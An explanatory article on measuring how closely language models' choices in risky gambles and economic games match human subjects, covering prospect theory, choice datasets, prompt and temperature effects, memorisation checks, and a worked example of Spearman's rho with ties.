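# Rank correlation with human subjects as a test of whether language models make human economic choices

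## What the test measures and why it is used

Economists study decisions by asking people to choose between options, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. In the last few years, researchers have given the same choices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with the people's. They can summarize the comparison with a rank correlation, a single number that measures how closely a model and a group of people agree on which gambles are more attractive.

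Once a model has answered many problems of this kind, a researcher can ask whether it chooses as people do, and whether its choices are consistent, meaning that one stable set of preferences could have produced all of them. Rank correlation with human subjects measures only the similarity to people, and it requires human answers to every problem. Researchers can check consistency from the model's choices alone, since a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is inconsistent whatever people would have chosen.

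Several recent studies treat a model's consistency and its similarity to humans as separate questions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, scored models on four axioms of rational choice before comparing their decisions with human ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines six indices of how well a model's forced choices conform to the axioms of utility theory and related restrictions. Economists have older tools for assessing consistency, including the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which apply to choices made within a budget. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, measures similarity with a correlation and treats consistency as a separate trait.

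### What a choice experiment records

In an economic choice experiment, subjects, who are usually paid, choose between options whose payoffs the experimenter has stated. Most of the problems concern risk, delay or sharing. Risk problems offer gambles with stated odds. Delay problems offer a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, or use a game in which waiting reduces the payoff. In the bargaining task that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave to models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, the money at stake loses value with each round that passes without a deal.

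In sharing problems, one person's choice affects what somebody else gets. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money as they please. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that responders almost always accept half or more of the sum and almost never accept less than a tenth. If they cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer.

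A well-known experiment on risk shows the procedure. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble beside seven sure sums, and the student marked whether they preferred each sum to the gamble. A second list of seven sums narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest sum the student accepted and the highest they rejected served as the gamble's cash value to that student.

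Each student got a flat $25. Many experimenters prefer to pay people according to what they choose, so that a careless answer costs them money, but Tversky and Kahneman had seen little difference between the two methods for gambles like these. In their earlier and more famous study, *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), they used no real stakes and asked students and university faculty to imagine facing each choice.

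The rank correlation is calculated from choice shares. A choice share is the fraction of people who pick a given option in one problem. Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a family at the time, or an 80% chance of 4,000. The certain option had a choice share of 0.80. To get the matching figure for a model, a researcher can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability the model assigns to each answer.

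Shares are steadier than single answers, which often differ when the same person is asked again. When Tversky and Kahneman showed their students six of the gambles again in another session, the correlation between the earlier and later cash values averaged only 0.55.

### Expected value and prospect theory

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the half chance of $10 it is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5, the same as the sure amount. The usual standard of rational choice in these studies is the expected-value rule, which is to always choose the gamble with the highest expected value. The rule allows either option here, but people usually aren't indifferent in such cases. The students in the 1992 study put a median value of $21 on a half chance of $50 and $36 on a half chance of $100, both below the expected value, so it would be surprising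 if most people turned down the $5.

In the problem with the Israeli pounds, the gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, more than the sure 3,000, but four people in five declined it. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the same sums into losses, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's expected loss was larger, at 3,200. The majority went against expected value both times, avoiding risk when they stood to gain and taking it when they stood to lose.

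The two psychologists developed prospect theory to account for such results. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now rather than in terms of total wealth. Each further dollar matters less than the one before, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. (In the 1992 data, people accepted an even chance of winning or losing only when the possible gain was about twice the possible loss.) People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and moderate or high ones smaller.

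Together these assumptions yield a fourfold pattern, which appears in the students' median cash values for $100 gambles. They valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, and a 95% chance at only $78, well below its expected value of $95. Their attitude to risk reversed for losses. They considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, so they would pay more than the expected loss of $5 to avoid it, and a 95% chance only as bad as a sure loss of $84.

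Departing from expected value does not by itself make these choices irrational. A person may sensibly care more about their first thousand pounds than their fourth. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows for this by replacing each sum x with its worth to the person, u(x), before multiplying by the probabilities. Pairs of choices pose a harder problem for human rationality. Kahneman and Tversky also asked the same 95 people to choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and 65% took the chance of 4,000.

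If the utility of receiving nothing is zero, someone who chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Someone who chooses a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 must have 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000). No set of utilities satisfies both inequalities, yet more than half of the respondents violated expected utility theory on this pair of problems. A model that copied the majority on every problem would therefore match people perfectly but fail the consistency check.

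### The idea of a rank correlation

Suppose a researcher knows what share of people took each of a thousand gambles. The researcher ranks the gambles by that share, then ranks them again by how often the model took them. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when knowing one order doesn't help in guessing the other.

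Rank correlation compares only the order of the choice rates. If people take three gambles 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and a model takes them 5%, 10% and 95% of the time, rho is 1, even though the model's rate differs from the human rate by at least 25 percentage points on every gamble.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used rho in this way on nearly ten thousand gambles. They illustrate the task with a choice between $5 and a half chance of $10. They also correlated the models' answers with the expected-value rule, which is useful because a model can have a moderate correlation with people just by following that rule, as people sometimes do.

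### Models as stand-ins for people

The older reason to want a model that chooses like people is to avoid having to ask people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, named the idea *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* resources and preferences and deduce what it would do. Horton and his coauthors proposed giving a language model the same things in a written prompt and simulating the scenario. They expected this to work because the training text is full of people bargaining, shopping and deciding whether to take a job, and includes much of published social science.

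The first draft used versions of GPT-3, an outdated OpenAI model, and the 2026 revision repeats the exercise with dozens of newer models. In one experiment, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the people in the original survey called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 did too every time the prompt assigned it left-leaning politics, but it rated the increase less harshly when the prompt made it a conservative or a libertarian. Another experiment tested for status quo bias, the human tendency to favour the option already in place. Some models showed it strongly and others barely at all, which is a reason to distrust general claims about what language models choose.

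Horton and colleagues see simulation mainly as a cheap pilot study, and think that results about people still need to be confirmed with human subjects. They disclose a financial interest in a company whose software runs such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic. Their evidence was mostly qualitative, showing that the model's answers moved in the same direction as the human ones.

Agreement in direction is an easy standard to meet. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a replication of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human samples had shown none. A correlation over many problems is a stricter test because the model must put the stronger and weaker cases in the right order. But it still covers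 only problems that people have already answered, and models are meant to stand in for people on problems they haven't. Liang sees no guarantee that the resemblance will extend to those, because a model's behaviour in a new task need not agree with its behaviour in old ones.

### Models that advise and act

The other use is newer and mostly outside research. People now let models advise them on money and shop for them. *Artificial Finance* (2025) describes AI systems that help with investments and retirement planning, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) examines whether shopping agents optimise rationally, as economic theory assumes, or have biases and quirks of their own. The evidence so far suggests that they are at least partly biased. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted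 agents' decisions.

The two uses can require different behavior from a model. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, and varied the sentence describing the situation. In one pair of scenarios, the buyer paid either with a gift card or from a checking account, and kept any unspent balance in both cases. A dollar saved is worth about the same either way, but the gift card raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. Similar changes affect human shoppers too. A firm that uses a model to forecast how gift cards affect sales needs the model to show this effect, while someone using a model as an agent to buy a kitchen knife would presumably prefer that it didn't.

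Liu and colleagues would train separate models to resolve the conflict. Models meant to simulate people would keep human tendencies such as cutting corners to save effort, while models meant to meet people's expectations would not. Shapira and colleagues also describe a trade-off between optimising models for human use and using them as proxies for human behaviour.

An adviser should still take into account how people choose. A client who prefers $5 to a 50% chance of $10 has a taste for safety, and an agent that gambled with the client's money because the expected values were equal would serve the client badly. But the client doesn't need the agent to copy people's contradictory choices or their tendency to be swayed by sunk costs.

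### What "behavioural alignment" means

Researchers often read a high correlation with human choices as a sign of behavioural alignment, meaning that the choices a model makes or predicts are close to those people make on the same problems. This does not imply that the model is safe or has good values. The term can be confusing because AI developers also use "alignment" for the training that makes a model helpful and acceptable to its users. Shapira and colleagues call models "aligned" in that sense, and found that in games of many rounds those models were usually worse at predicting people than the versions without the extra training.

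Matching human choices is also not the same as choosing well. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) classifies each model answer as rational, human-like or other, and counts an answer as human-like only if it is irrational and matches the most common human response. Rank correlation does not make this distinction. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI agents in simulated markets were still influenced by the price they had paid for an asset, which is a sunk cost and should not affect whether to sell. Human investors make the same mistake, so on a set of selling decisions it would tend to raise a model's correlation with people, just as a shared preference for the sure $5 would on a set of gambles.

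## Choosing the problems, the human data and the way the model is asked

Two teams can test the same model against the same experiment and report very different correlations, because each team first has to decide what to rank, whose answers to use, what to ask the model, and how to turn its replies into choice shares.

### Problems, people or treatment effects

The results of an experiment form a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each gamble. The average of a column is the share of people who took that gamble. Correlating these shares with the model's shares tests whether people and the model find the same gambles attractive. The average of a row measures one person's willingness to gamble, and a correlation across rows tests whether the model can tell cautious people from bold ones. If the experiment had two versions, the difference between their averages is a treatment effect.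 A correlation across many treatment effects tests whether the model reacts to changes in the experiment as people do.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If it takes each gamble exactly as often as the average person does, no matter whom it is supposed to be imitating, its correlation across gambles will be perfect but its correlation across people will be about zero. If it gives away $20 more than people do in every sharing game, its treatment effects may still be right even though its amounts are wrong, because the extra $20 cancels out when one treatment's average is subtracted from another's.

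The best-known high correlation in this area concerns treatment effects. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They used GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model, to simulate how such samples would respond, and estimated each treatment's effect from the simulated answers. The predicted and actual effects had a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.85, a measure that uses the sizes of the effects rather than their ranks.

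The team later published the study in *Nature*. According to Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation can't detect this, since doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares GPT-4 with a rule that always predicts no effect, using 156 hypothesised effects from the same experiments, for which r was 0.81. GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the rule's, but 66% lower after its predictions were rescaled by a factor estimated from the other experiments. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained information about which treatments work better, but human data was needed to correct their estimates of how well the treatments work.

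The high correlation was also limited to some kinds of results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in how demographic groups responded to a treatment.

Correlations across individual people tend to be far lower. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports results for GPT-4o simulations of real participants, built from interviews with them. The correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.11 for the amount given in the dictator game, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across all five economic-game measures. The effect sizes of the simulations and the participants had a correlation of 0.68 across five published experiments, but with so few experiments the confidence interval ran from −0.50 to 0.98. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not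 ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views.

A high rate of agreement can hide a model's failure to predict how people differ. If 90% of people cooperate in a game, a model that predicts cooperation for everyone is right 90% of the time but can't identify who will defect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), the model's results agreed with the human ones in 91 of 108 tests of whether a personal characteristic changed a treatment's effect. In all 91, neither the model's results nor the human ones showed a significant difference.

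Most tests of economic choice rank decision problems. One correlation across treatment effects reached 0.85, but that alone is no reason to expect correlations across decision problems to be as high.

### The human answers

The largest public collection of risky choices is choices13k, which the psychologist Joshua Peterson and others described in 2021. It has 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The dataset has no personal details about the participants, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model predicts how different groups choose.

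Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems. They left out the ones that hid some of the probabilities and the ones in which people got no feedback on their choices. The human shares may therefore reflect some learning from feedback, which the models didn't get. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, wanted problems with neither feedback nor hidden probabilities, and found only 1,039 in the whole collection.

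Their main data came from TextualChoices-1K, a newer set of 1,000 problems that describe gambles in words, without numbers. Its creators drew payoffs and probabilities at random and had a language model write the descriptions from them. About 31 people answered each problem. Each person saw five problems, made one choice in each without feedback, and earned a bonus that depended on how the chosen options paid out.

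Describing the options in words instead of numbers can change which choices are reasonable. One problem sets a sure payoff of 1 against a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. Anyone who sees the numbers should take the gamble, because it always pays more. The text describes the sure payoff as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the gamble as an option for risk-takers, so a careful reader could sensibly choose either. The text problems resemble everyday decisions more than numerical gambles do, but people can't follow the expected-value rule when they can't see the values. The descriptions may also be unusually easy for language models to interpret, because a language model wrote them.

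In both datasets, few people answered each problem, so the choice shares are noisy. If a fraction p of the population would take a gamble, and n people answer independently, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 15, the standard error is √(0.25/15) ≈ 0.13, so a gamble that half the population would take will often have an observed share of 0.4 or 0.6. With 31 people the standard error is 0.09, and with the 95 people who answered Kahneman and Tversky's problem about Israeli pounds it would be 0.05.

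The repeated answers in choices13k reduce the standard error less than independent answers would, because a person who takes a gamble once will probably take it again. The standard error would fall to 0.06 if all 75 answers from 15 people were independent, but it is about 0.10 if the correlation between one person's answers is 0.5.

Noise of this size changes the order of the problems. If 50% of the population would choose one gamble and 60% would choose another, a sample with 15 independent answers to each will put them in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time and tie them about one time in eight. With 31 answers to each, the order is still wrong 18% of the time. Even a model that matched the population's true shares would fall short of a perfect correlation with such data. Hullman and colleagues found that few studies comparing models with people considered noise or bias in the human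 data.

Measuring treatment effects requires much larger samples, because they are differences between two noisy averages and are often small. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 540 people in each of its two groups to show that a separate prediction falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human effect. For 63% of the 156 effects they examined, the human data were too imprecise for any prediction to pass this test.

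A researcher collecting new data on a fixed budget has to balance the number of problems against the number of people per problem. Adding problems covers more kinds of choice and makes the estimated correlation less variable, while adding people per problem reduces the noise that lowers the correlation.

### What to ask the model

Liu and colleagues presented the gambles to models using three prompts, each describing two gambling machines with their payoffs and probabilities. One prompt asked which machine "a person" would choose, another asked what percentage of a group would choose each, and the third asked the model to choose for itself.

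Asking which option one person would choose and asking what percentage of people would choose it can have different correct answers. If 60% of people choose machine A, the best guess about any single person is A. A model that could predict the human shares perfectly might therefore answer A every time, and a researcher counting its answers would record a share of 100%. Every problem with a majority for A would then tie at the top of the ranking. Asking for percentages avoids this, provided the model is good at expressing its predictions as percentages.

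Asking the model to choose for itself measures its own preferences and doesn't require it to know anything about people. This suits tests of agents that shop or invest. For forecasts of human behaviour, it is more suitable to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

Liu and colleagues got similar results with all three wordings, although answers in percentages followed the expected-value rule somewhat less when the models reasoned first. They could not say whether the models predicted people worse than other people would, because they had no human predictions for these problems. Earlier research suggests that humans also make this mistake, expecting others to be closer to risk-neutral (indifferent between gambles with the same expected value) than they are themselves.

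Smaller details of the wording can also matter. Liu and colleagues told the models that the goal was to receive as many dollars as possible, which could encourage them to calculate expected values. They also said that the chooser would get 10% of the reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. If the choice is between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $20, the expected-value rule favours the sure dollar, because the gamble's expected value is zero. But the sure dollar earns a bonus of 10 cents, while the gamble earns $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1 on average. Someone who read the instructions closely and wanted the largest average bonus would therefore take the gamble, and would look irrational under the expected-value rule.

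Marantz and Plonsky varied the form of the reply, asking their models for a plain choice, a preference score from 0 to 100, or a choice with a confidence rating. A score or rating can separate two problems even if the model would choose the same option in both. They then used a regression to convert the models' answers into predicted human shares. If the regression fits a rising straight line to a single predictor, it can correct the levels of the predictions and so reduce the mean squared error, but it doesn't change the order of the problems, so rho stays the same.

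### From replies to a choice share

When a researcher asks a language model the same question many times and counts the answers, the answers can vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. It assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the answers A and B have scores a and b, and the temperature is T, the probability of A rather than B is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)). If A has a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that probability to 0.77, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring answer approaches 1.

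For one-word answers, temperature changes the shares but not their order. If A is more likely in one problem than in another at some temperature, it is more likely at every temperature above zero. In principle, rho therefore stays the same, though the mean squared error can change considerably. At a temperature of zero, every share becomes 0 or 1, and the resulting ties remove most of the order.

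With some models, researchers can read the probabilities of the answer words directly, as Shapira and colleagues did for 120 pairs of models. A single query then gives the exact share of each answer, but only if the model answers straight away. If it reasons first, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

Estimating a model's choice shares from a sample of replies adds noise. For most of the models that answered directly, Liu and colleagues collected one reply per human participant, between 15 and 33 for each problem, at a temperature of 0.7. This made the models' shares about as noisy as the human ones. Collecting more replies would have reduced the noise, and it costs far less than recruiting more people. For GPT-4o they collected only one reply per problem, and they think this is probably why it matched people less well than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

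They also tried GPT-4o at several temperatures and concluded that temperature made little difference, except that very high temperatures made its reasoning too garbled to end in an answer. This understates the variation in the direct answers, whose correlation with people's ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 with no clear trend. The variation could be sampling noise rather than an effect of temperature, but either way a single run at a single setting isn't a reliable measurement.

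Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, can remove all variation between repeated replies to the same problem. In a trial on 1,000 decisions, Liu and colleagues got the same answer every time even at a temperature of 0.7, so they switched to one reply per problem at a temperature of zero. The model's ranking then has only two levels, while the human ranking has many. Writing out the reasoning also moves the answers towards the expected-value rule, so a researcher can't treat it as a neutral way to get clearer replies.

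Some replies contain no usable answer because the model refuses to gamble or explains the problem without choosing. Researchers usually discard these replies and keep asking. Suppose a model gives 40 safe choices, 20 risky ones and 40 refusals. The safe option's share of the valid answers is 0.67, but it could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80 if the model had answered every time. Refusals can also change the ranking if they are more common in some problems than others.

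### Option order and memorised experiments

Models sometimes favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. If a model favours the first option, and the safer gamble comes first in only some of the problems, the ranking will partly reflect the layout. Liu and colleagues shuffled the options to reduce this bias. The bias averages out if the options are reshuffled for each of many replies to the same problem, but with only one reply per problem, shuffling just turns it into noise. It is safer to ask every problem equally often in both orders.

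Memorisation is harder to rule out because textbooks and articles describe Kahneman and Tversky's problems along with the percentages who chose each option. A model trained on these texts could repeat the results without choosing as people do. In a sample of 53 studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss, only one compared models with people on scenarios new to the models. That study, by Hewitt and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished experiments that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, which is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just recalling published results.

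Researchers can also check for memorisation by asking a model about an experiment. Shao and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 about one that told Americans what percentage of their compatriots wanted people to fight global warming. The model recognised the experiment in all 20 calls but never reproduced the percentage. This reduces the worry about memorisation but doesn't eliminate it, because recognising an experiment could still help a model predict which result the experimenters expected.

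Another check for memorisation is to reword the problem. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) took a classic experiment on judging probabilities from bingo balls and recast it as a problem about a pond. The accuracy of GPT-4 went from 0.85 to 0.83 and that of GPT-4o from 0.94 to 0.92, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 0.63 to 0.69. None of the changes was statistically significant. The rewording was meant to test for effects of context, but a model that depended on the familiar wording should have done worse. The test wasn't very sensitive, because the GPT-3.5 comparison had a standard error of about 7 percentage points and could easily have missed a real change of 10.

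Hullman and colleagues describe a statistical method that works even if the model has memorised some of the problems. The researcher defines the full set of problems in advance, for instance by combining chosen payoffs and probabilities, and gives people a random sample. Memorised problems should then be about as common in the sample as in the full set, so the model's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the full set. A researcher who adjusts the prompt to improve the match with people's choices has to use separate problems for that. The method does not support conclusions about problems outside the full set.

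### Personas and answer formats

A persona is a prompt's description of who the model should pretend to be, such as a 60-year-old woman or a mathematician. Researchers use personas to make the replies vary as a human sample would, or to compare groups. The evidence that they bring a model closer to people is weak. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o six combinations of age and sex, the results hardly changed. They also asked it to predict the choices of a monkey. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for the monkey, so these predictions matched human choices better than those for any of the six human profiles, with a rho of 0.63 against 0.53 to 0.55.

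Marantz and Plonsky wrote ten "personalities" from a psychological theory of choice, including a Guardian who is sensitive to the difference between gains and losses. Models prompted to act as decision makers, with or without these personalities, had mean squared errors of about 0.02 on TextualChoices-1K. Marantz and Plonsky also trained a version of GPT-4o on the human choices, and its error was 0.012. With about 31 people per problem, sampling noise alone would produce an error of up to 0.008, so the trained model had little room to improve.

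Personas can also distort comparisons between groups. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) finds that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups. Personas can still be useful for estimating treatment effects. Shao and colleagues built one from each real respondent's earlier answers and ran it through both versions of the experiment, so that only the treatment changed.

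In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) systematically tested several of these design choices. They had reviewed 12 published studies of models in economic and related decision tasks and found little agreement about method. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, for example, and only four studies reported how many replies were invalid. They ran their own experiments on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models divided points in budget tasks, which measure consistency, and made choices in four games, which measure preferences such as generosity and caution. Wang and colleagues then changed one feature of the prompt at a time and counted how many tests showed a significant change.

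| Change to the prompt | Consistency in budget tasks | Choices in games |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a persona | 0 of 112 tests | 100 of 280 tests |
| Asking all questions at once | 6 of 8 tests | Not tested |
| Offering multiple-choice answers | 4 of 8 tests | 11 of 20 tests |

The games are more relevant to a comparison with human choices. Multiple-choice answers changed 55% of the results in the games and personas changed 36%, although the difference between the two rates was not significant at the 5% level. Occupations had more influence than other personal details (48% against 26%). Personas also mattered much more for a player deciding whether to accept an offer in the ultimatum game than for one contributing to a shared fund.

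These rates measure how often a change was detectable, not how large it was. Some models hardly vary from run to run, so even a tiny shift counts as significant. GPT-4o, for example, was willing to accept $1 in the ultimatum game in all 100 runs. Two of the six changes from asking all the budget questions at once were smaller than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The large drops in consistency all came from the two small models, so newer and larger models may be less sensitive to whether the questions are asked together. The changes in the games affected all four models.

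Wang and colleagues recommend using the default temperature with a fixed random seed, which makes the draws repeatable, and avoiding personas unless the research question requires them. They also recommend describing payment as in a human experiment, including examples and comprehension questions for complex tasks, and reporting the proportion of invalid replies. They advise asking a series of questions one at a time in a single conversation, as human subjects would see them. Earlier answers can then influence later ones, which is a drawback for a correlation across problems. Starting a new conversation for each problem prevents this.

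Finally, they recommend letting the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list. This is easy in a sharing game, where the model can name any amount and the researcher can rank the averages. It doesn't work for problems like those in choices13k, where the model has to choose between the same two options that people had.

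## Computing the rank correlation

To compute rho, a researcher applies the formula for the Pearson correlation to ranks instead of shares. Let R_i be the rank of problem i by the share of people who chose the riskier gamble, from 1 for the lowest share to n for the highest, and let S_i be its rank by the model's share. With R̄ and S̄ for the average ranks,

ρ = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²]

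The top of the fraction is large when the same problems rank high for both people and the model. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. If no two problems share a rank, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i = R_i − S_i. This shortcut is popular because it is easy to work out by hand, but it gives wrong answers when there are ties.

### An example with eight problems

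Suppose eight problems each offer a safer and a riskier gamble. The table gives invented shares choosing the riskier one, with ranks in brackets.

| Problem | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 (8) | 0.99 (8) | 0.52 (6) | 1 (6.5) |
| 2 | 0.71 (7) | 0.97 (6) | 0.55 (8) | 1 (6.5) |
| 3 | 0.64 (6) | 0.98 (7) | 0.49 (3) | 1 (6.5) |
| 4 | 0.55 (5) | 0.90 (5) | 0.50 (4) | 1 (6.5) |
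| 5 | 0.48 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 0.47 (1) | 0 (2.5) |
| 6 | 0.37 (3) | 0.10 (3) | 0.53 (7) | 0 (2.5) |
| 7 | 0.29 (2) | 0.05 (2) | 0.48 (2) | 0 (2.5) |
| 8 | 0.16 (1) | 0.01 (1) | 0.51 (5) | 0 (2.5) |

Model A's ranking matches the human ranking except that problems 2 and 3 are swapped. Its squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/504 = 0.976. Model B's rank differences are 2, −1, 3, 1, 3, −4, 0 and −4. Their squares add up to 56, so rho is 1 − 336/504 = 0.333.

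The mean squared error ranks these two models in the opposite order. It is 0.062 for Model A and 0.041 for Model B, so B's shares are closer to the human ones on average, even though B is poor at predicting which gambles people like.

Model B achieves this by staying near 50% on every problem. The human shares average almost exactly 50%, so a model that always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.043. Model A separates popular gambles from unpopular ones but exaggerates the difference, giving 0.90 where the human share is 0.55 and 0.05 where it is 0.29.

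The error can be split into three parts:

MSE = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2 s_x s_y (1 − r)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average human and model shares, s_x and s_y are their standard deviations, and r is the Pearson correlation between the shares. The standard deviation is 0.21 for people, 0.42 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B. Model A's excessive spread accounts for 0.047 of its error of 0.062. Only the last part depends on the correlation, and it is proportional to the model's standard deviation. If a model's answers hardly vary, varying in the wrong direction therefore adds very little to its error. This part is 0.007 for Model B and 0.012 for Model A, although r is 0.31 for B and 0.93 for A.

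Exaggeration is also easy to correct with a regression. Fitting a straight line to the human shares reduces the error to 0.006 for Model A but only to 0.039 for Model B. These figures are slightly optimistic because the same eight problems are used to fit the line and measure the error. But without human data to fit the line, someone who needs the actual percentages would do better using Model B or guessing 50% for every problem.

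Real models don't often produce such a clean reversal. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* reports both measures but relies mainly on a correlation, on the grounds that squared error may not show whether two sets of choices rise and fall together. The two measures typically led to the same conclusions about fit in its data.

### Ties and models that never vary

Model C always gives the same answer to a given problem. It takes the riskier gamble in problems 1 to 4 and the safer one in problems 5 to 8, matching the majority of people in all eight. Its rho is still below 1 because people distinguish between problems that Model C treats alike.

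Tied problems share the average of the ranks they occupy. Problems 1 to 4 occupy ranks 5 to 8, so each gets 6.5, and the other four each get 2.5. The full formula then gives 32/√(42 × 32) = 0.873. The shortcut gives 0.881, which is slightly too high, but its error can be much larger. If a model gives the same answer to every problem, the shortcut always produces exactly 0.5, whatever people chose.

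Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, give formulas from which one can work out the highest rho that a model with ties can reach. If the human shares have no ties and there are many problems, the limit is √(1 − P), where P is the probability that three problems drawn at random all have the same model share. For a model that answers only 0 or 1 and takes the riskier gamble in a fraction p of the problems, the limit becomes √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.866 for an even split, 0.69 if the model takes the riskier gamble in 80% of the problems, and 0.52 if it does so in 90%. (Pohle and colleagues call the version of rho used here "grade correlation" and keep the name Spearman's rho for one that does not adjust for ties.)

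This limit complicates comparisons with the expected-value rule, which also gives only 0 or 1. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question can have a correlation of 1 with the rule but not with people. If such a model correlates more strongly with the rule than with people, part of the gap may come from ties rather than from a tendency to calculate expected values.

Coarse shares do little harm if there are more than a few levels. With k equally common levels, the limit on the correlation is √(1 − 1/k²). Ten replies per problem allow 11 different shares, for which the limit is 0.996. But this only helps if the replies vary, and often they don't. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play ten roles in classic economic games. With a standard prompt, its choices in most roles clustered on one or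 two values, while people's choices were widely spread. For such a model, answer probabilities or predicted percentages are more useful than repeated choices.

### Which option to count

So far each share has been the share choosing the riskier gamble. A researcher might find it more natural to use the share choosing the gamble that most people preferred. In problems 5 to 8 that was the safer gamble, so the researcher would subtract both the human and the model shares from 1. The human shares there would become 0.52, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.84.

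Model C's share is now 1 in every problem, so all its ranks are equal, the formula's denominator is zero, and rho is undefined. This happens even though Model C agreed with the majority in all eight problems. Model A's rho falls from 0.976 to 0.909 and Model B's from 0.333 to −0.03. The models' answers have not changed, and the mean squared errors are the same as before, because reporting the share for the other option does not change the gap between the model's share and the human share.

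The recoded correlation instead measures whether the model is most decisive where people most agree. Its coding also depends on the human results. In problem 5, 48% of people took the riskier gamble. If a slightly different sample had given 52%, Model A's recoded share would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, even though the model's choices were the same.

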